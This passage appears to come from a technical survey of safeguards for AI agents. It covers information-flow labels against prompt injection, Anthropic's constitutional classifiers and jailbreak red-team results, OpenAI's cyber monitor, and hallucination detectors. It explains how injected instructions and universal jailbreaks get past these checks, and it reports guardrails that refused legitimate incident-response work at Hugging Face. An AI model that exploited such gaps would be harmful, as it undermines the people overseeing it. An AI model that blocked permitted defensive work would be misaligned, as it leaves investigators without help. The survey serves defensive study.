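Hiding values lowered the task completion rate by about 6 percentage points on average, and the policy checks lowered it by another 17. Because every task was legitimate, those 17 points are the closest this test comes to a false alarm rate. In the travel environment, hiding values hurt performance more than it helped. Many travel tools are allowed to run on untrusted data, so the simpler agent lost little by reading it.

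Some failures were unavoidable under the policy. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids when an outsider could have written the file. Other failures were the model's own mistakes, such as confusing the names of hidden values. GPT-4o made more of these mistakes and averaged only 50% with policy checks, though newer models may make fewer.

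### Later systems

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that a comparison with an unprotected agent is misleading, because in practice a person has to approve that agent's risky actions. They measured the share of AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3%. Labels and policy checks raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES raised it to 50.1%.

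Their own system, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but gives the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

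Fewer approvals also mean each one matters more. If the user vouches for an email that contains an injected instruction, the system treats the instruction as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would stop harmful actions, but few of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did so.

CaMeL and SPA make different compromises from FIDES. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL as separating the agent's plan from the data it handles. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on anything the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the agent open a hidden value and accept the restrictions that follow. *SPA* (2026) applies labels to agents that keep data from one request to the next. It also checks what the agent displays, which FIDES does not do by default. That check would matter if staff with different permissions shared one assistant.

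FLOWSEAL, which Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) present in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, labels private records by owner and checks every outgoing tool call. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate language model compares the message with the protected records and blocks the message if any of it derives from them. The data's owner can then authorise the disclosure.

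In tests where people tried to trick the agent into disclosing information, FLOWSEAL leaked 0% to 3.3% of the protected items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%. None of those tasks involved sensitive information, so the figure does not show how well FLOWSEAL handles disclosures that the owner wants. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, but they say it leaves policy enforcement to the language model, which contradicts Costa and colleagues' account.

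Microsoft has added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). GitHub's command-line coding agent also has experimental support for FIDES, but Microsoft says this support does not yet cover all tools.

### What the guarantee depends on

Costa and colleagues show that FIDES's type of label checking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which means that the agent's steps must not copy any secret to a public place. Formally, if two versions of an organisation's data, d₁ and d₂, differ only in their secrets, and g is the combined effect of the steps the agent took, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must be identical in everything public.

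This guarantee holds only if the labels are correct. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label a payroll tool leaves the payroll data unprotected. Microsoft has asked users whether a stricter default would be better. GitHub labels files in private repositories as trusted, although an employee may have pasted an outsider's text into one. A wrong label also causes the same error every time, whereas a detector that checks each message separately might catch the second leak after missing the first. An operator could use a classifier to assign labels, but its misses and false alarms would then affect every later check.

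The checks must also cover every channel data can leave through. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) lists code execution, web requests and file writing among the outgoing channels in common agent frameworks, and a single script can use all three. A chat window that automatically loads a link can also send data to the linked site, so Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels.

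Explicit secrecy does not cover the timing or size of network messages, or what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to write to the agency only if the overtime budget still has money left. The agency learns something about the budget from whether an email arrives, even if the email contains no figures. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent such inferences, because doing so would mean blocking almost every public action after the agent had read a secret.

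Finally, the exceptions have to be sound. The operator has to let some information out of the payroll file for the staffing agency to get its total. Every system above allows such releases on grounds weaker than proof, such as a user's approval or the assumption that a decision based on trusted data is intentional. FLOWSEAL's proof shows that protected information can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the language model that compares messages with records wrongly passes a message, so the protection depends on that model's recall.

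HR could make a sound, narrow exception for the payroll total by approving a small fixed program that adds up the temporary staff's hours, and marking only its result as readable by the agency. If the file stayed hidden, the assistant could pass the file's name to the program and send the total without reading the salaries.

Network filters can cover some of the channels that labels miss. If the firewall lets the agent's machine connect only to the tool gateway, a script on that machine cannot connect directly to the internet. The operator can also compare the firewall's log with the gateway's and investigate any connection that does not match a tool call.

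## Harmful content: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Labels and network filters control who receives data, so they would not stop an agent from sending an approved recipient instructions for making a chemical weapon. Such instructions need not contain any protected data. To catch them, a detector has to assess what the text would help someone do.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models that read what people ask Claude and what Claude answers, and stop answers that would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse such requests, but people find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice would need detailed, reliable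 answers about nearly all of them.

### From a written list to a classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a "constitution" made up of two lists in plain English, one of forbidden content and one of permitted content.

As a harmless example, suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that may discuss a new crime novel but must not reveal the murderer. The forbidden list would include naming the murderer and confirming or ruling out a suspect. The permitted list would include the opening chapters, the author's life and the murderers in other novels. The last entry is useful because it is close to the forbidden content.

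Anthropic's lists for chemical weapons work the same way. The forbidden list covers obtaining, producing and using certain chemicals as weapons, while the permitted list covers subjects such as school chemistry and common medicines. The permitted list also includes harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier is meant to detect only content about chemical weapons.

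The lists become a classifier in four steps:

- A language model that has no training to refuse writes questions for the entries on both lists, with harmful and harmless answers. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
- Software then augments the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks. The meaning and the label stay the same, so the classifier has to learn more than particular phrases.
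- The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text.
- They train a language model on all of this to separate harmful text from harmless text.

If the rules change, the developers can edit the lists and generate new examples, which is much faster than collecting and labelling real conversations.

The classifier produces a score, so the developers also need to choose a threshold. The first version had one classifier for questions and another for answers. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept those that stayed within limits on false alarms. For example, the refusal rate on the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. From the remaining pairs, they chose the one that caught the most attacks.

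This procedure helps explain why the permitted list matters. If a classifier gives innocent chemistry questions high scores, the developers have to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, which lets more attacks through. Adding examples from the permitted list improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%.

### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

Chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it. A classifier that waited for the complete answer would either delay every answer or act after the user had read it. Anthropic's output classifier therefore estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful.

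Suppose the publisher's chatbot writes, "Only one person had a key to the greenhouse, and that was". The score might be 0.01 after the first word, 0.3 after "greenhouse" and 0.9 after "that was". With a threshold of 0.8, the system stops the answer before the name appears.

Each training example has one label for the whole answer, while the classifier has to make a prediction at every token. If y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the prediction after token t, training reduces this sum:

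loss = −Σₜ [ y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ) ] + λ × (loss for predicting the next token)

The last term keeps the classifier from losing its general language ability, and λ sets the term's weight. During training, pₜ gradually changes from the current prediction to the highest prediction so far. This matches deployment, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

The system can still stop an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 answers to attacks and found 117 (1.17%) in which harmful information had appeared before the output classifier stopped the answer. In one test, a software bug also let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

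### Results of the first version

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, a practice called red teaming. About 183 of them were active, and the reward for a universal jailbreak was up to $15,000. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model compared each answer with one from an unprotected model and graded it by how much of the same information it contained.

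The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. No report contained more than five answers that matched the unprotected model's level of detail.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. Its resistance to attack is little evidence of how well a usable version would resist.

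Sharma and colleagues therefore built less restrictive classifiers with a constitution limited to chemical weapons. They tested these automatically on attacks that differed from the training examples, rather than having people attack them for thousands of hours. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

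Anthropic's later post about the first version, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty, but Sharma and colleagues report none. The post may refer to a different bug bounty, or it may count the report that depended on the software bug.

The added refusals were concentrated among people asking legitimate chemistry questions. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science problems, compared with 1.50% in an easier set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors. A chemistry student could therefore find the system very frustrating even though its average refusal rate is low.

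### Why a classifier needs the question

The first version checked questions and answers separately, so it could miss violations that only show when the two are read together. Suppose a reader asks the publisher's chatbot, "Is the murderer the gardener?" The question breaks no rule, because the chatbot can decline to say. The reply "Yes, he is" breaks no rule by itself either, since it could be about anything, but as an answer to that question it gives away the ending.

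*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. It assesses the question first. As Claude writes the answer, the classifier rereads it in light of the question.

Anthropic compared this design with a rebuilt first version in new red-team programmes with eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the rebuilt first version and 2 in 226,000 against the new design, about half the rate. But joint reading used 50% more compute because a larger model had to read the answers.

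### A cheap stage before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so a cheap classifier can check all of them and pass only the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. If the cheap stage costs c₁ per conversation, the expensive stage costs c₂, and the cheap stage passes on a share f, then:

average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Suppose the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per request and passes 5% of requests to a second stage that uses 20 units. The average is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per request, compared with 20 if the second stage alone ran on every request.

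The lightweight first stage can have a fairly high false positive rate because the second stage checks whatever it flags, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Its misses matter more, because the second stage never receives them. If the first stage passes on 98% of violations and the second flags 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. The operator should therefore set the first stage's threshold low and accept the extra traffic to the second.

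Cunningham and colleagues first used two language models, the larger needing about three times as much compute as the smaller. The smaller model passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one, so the average compute was 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 times that of the smaller model alone. The smaller model accounted for 77% of this total, so further savings had to come from it.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the smaller model with an activation probe, which uses numbers that Claude has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe adds almost no computation, so nearly all the remaining computation comes from the 5.5% of traffic it passes on. That gives 0.055 × 3 = 0.165, about an eighth of 1.3,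 which agrees with the eightfold saving they report.

The probe also has to work on unfinished answers. "Only one person had a key to the greenhouse" could begin an answer that names the murderer or one that merely describes the setting. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on this opening, because the same words appear under both labels. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

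wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens during training. Tokens with low scores have little effect on the loss, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless and react when the answer becomes harmful. The averaging prevents one odd word from stopping an answer. In tests on saved attacks, using both methods worked better than using either alone.

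When the probe passes an exchange on to the larger classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. The combination works because the two make different errors. Their scores on attacks were less closely correlated than those of two separate language models. Many of the pairs that Karne tested lacked this advantage, so an operator should test a pair before relying on it.

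### Results of the second version

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues built. Cost is relative to the rebuilt first version.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100% | 0.0187 (13 in 695,000) | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads question and answer | 150% | 0.0089 (2 in 226,000) | 0.038% |
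| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 (5 in 569,000) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 (1 in 198,000) | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well explained. If the rebuilt first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the original did, the final system would add about 0.8%.

The refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt first version to 0.05% in their final system. They contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which makes the fall look larger. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifier did.

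Anthropic measured the 0.05% flag rate in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the answers. At that rate, the system would flag 500 queries in a million. If 10 of the million were real attempts to get help with a weapon, at most 2% of the flags would be correct. This may still be acceptable, because a false flag denies one user an answer and nobody has to investigate it. A company that reported every flag to the police would need a far higher share of them to be correct.

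The red-team rates are the least certain figures in the table because they depend on so few vulnerabilities. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities, but would reveal one or none about 12% of the time, so the difference between the last two systems could easily be due to chance. The programmes also used partly different questions and rewards, and the systems protected different Claude models.

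Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that made it answer all eight questions. They also found no such attack on the system with two language models, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak is therefore only moderate evidence that a system is secure against a determined expert.

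The 2025 tests also covered only a chatbot answering prepared questions. An agent can do harm through a series of tool calls whose text looks ordinary, and the results for weapons questions do not show how often a classifier would catch such a series.

### OpenAI's monitor for cyber misuse

Harmful content is harder to identify when it concerns hacking than when it concerns chemical weapons, because defenders use many of the same hacking techniques as attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes another two-stage system for cybersecurity. A fast classifier determines whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model reasons about which category the answer belongs to and whether the user may receive it.

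OpenAI distinguishes three main categories:

- Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational work that someone could misuse.
- High-risk dual use covers advanced work such as complex exploits, searches for vulnerabilities by agents, and large-scale scanning, without theft of data or damage.
- Harmful actions include working malware, credential theft and destructive attacks on other people's systems.

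Anthropic's probe looks for harmful content, whereas OpenAI's first classifier looks only for a topic. A topic filter is simpler, and an attacker gains less by making a request sound innocent. But it also sends every harmless question about security to the slower model, whose workload therefore depends on what customers ask about. If half of a security company's conversations concern security, the slower model has to check half of them.

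The system card gives no recall, false positive rate or cost for this monitor. It reports that GPT-5.4 followed the cyber policy in 97.8% of difficult cases from real use and 98.7% of synthetic ones. These figures measure the model's own answers, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's results.

OpenAI also counts flags by account. An account that reaches a threshold gets a closer automated analysis and, in some cases, a human review. OpenAI may then warn the user, restrict access to the model's advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each of their users, so that one person's misuse doesn't have to cut off everyone else.

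Counting flags over time can make up for weak detection of single messages. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary messages and OpenAI reviews any account with at least three flags in a month. If flags are independent, about 1.4% of ordinary users who send 1,000 messages in that month would be reviewed. Someone who sent 50 requests for help with an attack would almost certainly be reviewed, even if the monitor caught only 30% of them, or about 15. But a security researcher who sent 1,000 messages, 2% of which were flagged, would have 20 flags, more than the attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor is likely to flag some valuable work.

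Companies have also changed how they respond to flagged use. OpenAI moved suspicious users of GPT-5.3 Codex, an earlier coding model, to a less capable model. With GPT-5.4, it stopped doing this for cyber use and began blocking individual messages for some customers. In July, CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US* reported that OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol had protections designed to block cyber work, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model.

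### Refusals during the Hugging Face investigation

These protections obstructed the investigation of the July intrusion at Hugging Face. To reconstruct the attack with a language model, the company's staff had to submit many real attack commands and the code the intruder had used to exploit and control machines. According to Hugging Face, the providers' guardrails could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so they blocked these requests.

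Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI to fend off autonomous* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not name the US model it had tried first. It is also unclear whether the model's own training or a separate classifier caused the refusals. One case is not enough to estimate a false positive rate.

The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face de um* (2026) attributes the model's advantage to control rather than performance, because no outside company could decide what it was allowed to analyse. Running it locally also kept the attacker's data inside Hugging Face.

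The refusals delayed investigators during an emergency, when they still had to find out which credentials the intruder had taken. The refusals did no good, because the attack had already happened. Borah (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, contrasts them with the lack of such safeguards in the test that led to the attack.

A better content classifier might not have helped, because an attacker who wants to improve an exploit and an investigator who wants to understand it may submit the same code. The classifier can correctly identify the code as dangerous and still block the investigator, since the text doesn't show who sent it or why. Asking users about their purpose is also unreliable. CNA notes that in recent breaches, attackers tricked models by presenting the work as defensive.

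### Access for trusted users

OpenAI checks identity separately, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives verified companies and other legitimate users access to high-risk dual-use capabilities. When CNA asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, OpenAI pointed to a 21 July blog post in which it said it had brought Hugging Face into the programme and was helping Hugging Face's teams use OpenAI's models to improve their defences. Anthropic did not immediately respond to CNA's question.

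Verification helps because it changes the base rate of attackers. Suppose one in ten anonymous users who submit exploit code is an attacker, but only one in 10,000 verified security teams is. Blocking the anonymous users would stop nine legitimate users for every attacker, while blocking the verified teams would stop 9,999 legitimate teams for every attacker. An operator could reasonably treat the same text differently depending on who submitted it.

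But Hugging Face joined the programme only after the attack, and a company that applies during an intrusion may have to wait when delay is most harmful. Attackers could also steal a trusted account, so the provider would still have to monitor how trusted accounts are used. Smaller organisations may find it harder to prove that they do legitimate security work.

Commentators on the case disagreed about how far to relax the safeguards. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued that all defenders need powerful, unrestricted models, especially open ones. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said that restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage when attackers can use other capable models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, favoured keeping the safeguards but controlling who gets which capabilities, an approach close to OpenAI's.

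Removing every restriction would also help attackers who lack the skill or hardware to run a strong open model. Trusted access seems the better policy for hosted models, as long as companies can enrol before they need it. Hugging Face recommends that companies also keep a capable, vetted model ready to run on their own machines. Investigators could then start work at once, but companies would have to pay for the hardware and test the model's accuracy before an incident.

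## Unsupported statements: detection by semantic entropy

A classifier trained to recognise help with weapons would pass an email that gives the staffing agency the wrong number of hours, because nothing in the text looks harmful.

### False, unsupported and misleading statements

Suppose the assistant tells the agency that temporary staff worked 1,240 hours in September. The statement is false if they worked a different number of hours. It is unsupported if the assistant's sources don't establish it. If the assistant never opened the payroll file and guessed correctly, the statement is true but unsupported. If the assistant read the file but a clerk had typed 1,240 instead of 1,420, the statement is supported but false.

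A statement can also be true and supported but still misleading. *RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not each sentence is literally true.

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both false and unsupported statements, so detectors with similar names can measure different things.

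| Detector | What it measures | Related property |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Whether a model's answers to one question differ in meaning | False, if the error varies |
| Token-level probe | Whether activations resemble those at invented names and dates | Unsupported by a web search |
| Citation check | Whether the cited source backs the claim | Unsupported by the given sources |
| Wider claim check | Whether evidence from a new search backs the claim | Unsupported by the available evidence |

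None of the four measures whether a statement is misleading.

### How semantic entropy works

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation to find what it calls confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model repeatedly asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

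The method has three steps:

1. The software puts the same question to the model several times, usually ten.
2. A language model compares the answers and groups those that entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. In reply to a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in the same group.
3. The software calculates the entropy over the groups:

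semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. In the main version, the shares also reflect the probability the model assigned to each answer. A simpler version only counts answers, so it also works on closed models, and it performed about as well. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

| How ten answers divide | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
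| One group of ten | 0 |
| Groups of eight and two | 0.50 nats |
| Five groups of two | 1.61 nats |
| Ten groups of one | 2.30 nats |

For the groups of eight and two, the entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or about 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. The operator chooses a threshold and treats answers with scores above it as unreliable. The score is calculated once for each question, so all ten answers get 0.50, including the eight that may be right.

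Without the grouping step, ten wordings of the same fact would count as ten different answers. But the software can group answers incorrectly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The software put these in separate groups and so wrongly flagged a correct answer.

### The original experiment

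Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. They used six open models, all now old, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They withheld the background passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. GPT-4 marked the answers.

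Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and question set, so a random wrong answer scored above a random right one 79% of the time. The averages were lower for ordinary entropy (0.691), asking the model whether its own answer was true (0.698), and a classifier trained on the model's internal states (0.687). The classifier did worse on questions that differed from its training questions, a problem that semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training.

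In a second test, GPT-4 wrote paragraph-long biographies of 21 people, and the experimenters extracted 150 factual claims, 45 of them wrong. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim could answer, then answered each question three more times, and the software averaged the entropies. Sampling whole paragraphs would not have worked, since one version might describe a person's family and the next their career. The method detected wrong claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it took 18 extra answers per claim.

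Tests on newer models have produced a similar range of results. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), the AUROC of semantic entropy on small models ran from 0.65 on medical questions to 0.88 on trivia. An operator therefore can't assume that a result on trivia will hold for its own tasks.

### Errors that the model repeats

The main limit of semantic entropy is that a model that gives the same answer ten times scores zero whether the answer is true or false. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not cover errors learned from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or false statements contradicted by information available to the model.

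Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all agreed with the original wrong answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse. This is nearly true by definition, because an error that never varies has the lowest possible entropy, and no correct answer can score lower.

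More worryingly, the other detectors also got worse. Scores for probes trained and tested on the same kind of question fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. Larger models also made far fewer inconsistent errors, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Semantic entropy may therefore miss a growing share of errors as models improve.

A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. When Tan and colleagues had another model read each answer and added a probe on that model's activations, the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93.

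Agents can also repeat an error for other reasons. If the payroll assistant adds up the wrong column, it will probably report the same wrong total each time the software prompts it. Repeating the whole task ten times might reveal the error, but that would cost about ten times as much, and the software would have to skip steps with lasting effects, such as sending the email.

A high semantic entropy score does not prove that a statement is false. A model asked to name a river in France could give ten different correct answers equally often and score 2.30 nats. A high score is therefore better used to select a statement for checking than to block it.

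### Cheaper alternatives to sampling

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation because the model has to write ten extra answers and a second model has to compare them. If all ten differ in meaning, the software compares 45 pairs, each in both directions.

Much of this computation may be unnecessary. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token as it writes, and the spread of these probabilities, called token entropy, can be used to measure uncertainty. In tests on GPT-4o in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), the average token entropy of a single answer equalled or beat semantic entropy on four of five sets of short questions. Semantic entropy was clearly better on program code, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.75. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) refines the single-answer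 method by comparing an answer's average and highest token entropy with those of answers known to be sound.

These scores save money but don't solve the problem of repeated errors. A score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.63 on the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues collected.

### Flagging invented names and dates as they appear

An activation probe needs no extra samples either, and it can identify which word is wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details while the model is still writing.

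Models wrote long answers on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and marked whether it found support. The probe learned to predict these marks from the activations at each token. A detail's score is the highest score among its tokens, which suits a phrase like "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong.

A stronger version also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model. This can change what the model writes, so developers need to limit how much its output differs from the original model's. The table gives results for Llama 3.3-70B.

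| Test | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Simple probe, AUROC | Stronger probe, AUROC | Stronger probe, recall at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The comparison on long answers somewhat favours the probes, because Claude labelled both their training data and the test data, while semantic entropy was not trained. The labels also contain errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a separate test, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged details.

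Suppose ten of the 100 names, dates and citations in a long answer are invented. At its detection and false-alarm rates for long factual answers, the stronger probe would flag about seven of the inventions and nine genuine details. A reader could check these 16 items quickly, but software that stopped the answer at the first flag would often stop at a genuine detail. When Obeso and colleagues let the probe stop answers, reducing errors by a worthwhile amount meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

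The probes also target details that don't exist, so they can miss a false connection between real ones. For example, if the assistant wrongly attributes September's hours to another agency the company uses, the probes may miss the error because both the figure and the name are real.

Operators who rent a closed model can't read its activations, but they may still be able to use probes. Probes trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC on text from another, so an operator could pass the closed model's answers through an open model and probe that model's activations, though they would have to run the open model too. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the simple probe with a small neural network and reports better detection.

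### Long answers and long tasks

Semantic entropy works less well on long answers because a model continues from whatever it has already written. If it invents a court case, the judge and date that follow can vary little between samples. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this effect in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In runs of consecutive unsupported claims, average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims than on the first, and there were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones.

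A threshold that catches the first unsupported claim may therefore miss later ones. An operator could treat the text after any flagged claim as suspect. The same experiments support this, since one unsupported claim made another more likely to follow, by 8% in the smallest of the four models and 71% in the largest. But the experiments come from a single-author preprint, and the figures may not apply to much larger models.

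An agent's errors can also build up across steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recorded runs of up to 50 steps by four models and asked the agents during the runs how confident they were. Their stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than an estimate based only on the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

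Accurate confidence at each step isn't enough to calculate the chance that the whole task is right. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, all ten will be right about 60% of the time. If errors always occur in the same runs, the figure is 95%. Lin and colleagues found that agents' errors were correlated, so an operator can't just multiply the probabilities.

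Researchers are also building tests of how well models can find the step where an error began. *AgentHallu* (2026) tests 13 models on this, using 693 recorded runs. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) includes runs in which an agent invents a premise while planning, as the payroll assistant would if it assumed that the manager had already approved the total. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which covers industrial work by groups of agents, a detector flags a run if any step contains an unsupported statement, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the run.

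### Checking each claim against a source

The other main approach uses evidence from outside the model. The software splits an answer into separate claims, retrieves documents relevant to each, and has a language model judge whether the documents support it. For example, "The agency, founded in 2009, supplied 48 workers in September" contains two claims, and the company register might support the first while the timesheets contradict the second.

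Unlike semantic entropy, checking claims against documents found by search can expose an error that the model repeats every time. It can also handle long reports, if the search is thorough enough. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on 621 claims from 15 research reports written by agents. Its own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, summarises them, and then asks detailed questions about each one. It searches again if the evidence is still insufficient. SAFE, an earlier checker, judges each claim from the short extracts that a Google search returns.

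The second and third columns below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Huang and colleagues report. All the checkers except the last used GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | about 80% | 59% | 55.9% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | about 22% | 1% | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | about 56% | 11% | 76.3% | $0.21 |
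| DeepFact-Eval | about 75% | 12% | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | about 80% | 8% | 87.2% | not given |

SAFE caught about as many unsupported claims as the best system, but only because it tended to label a claim unsupported whenever its search found nothing useful. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking claims, made the opposite mistake of counting documents as support when they only covered the same topic.

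Thorough checking is expensive. Checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232 one claim at a time, or $42 in groups of ten. With a two-stage design like Anthropic's, it would cost about $46 if a probe selected the most doubtful fifth of the claims for checking.

### When the source or the judge is wrong

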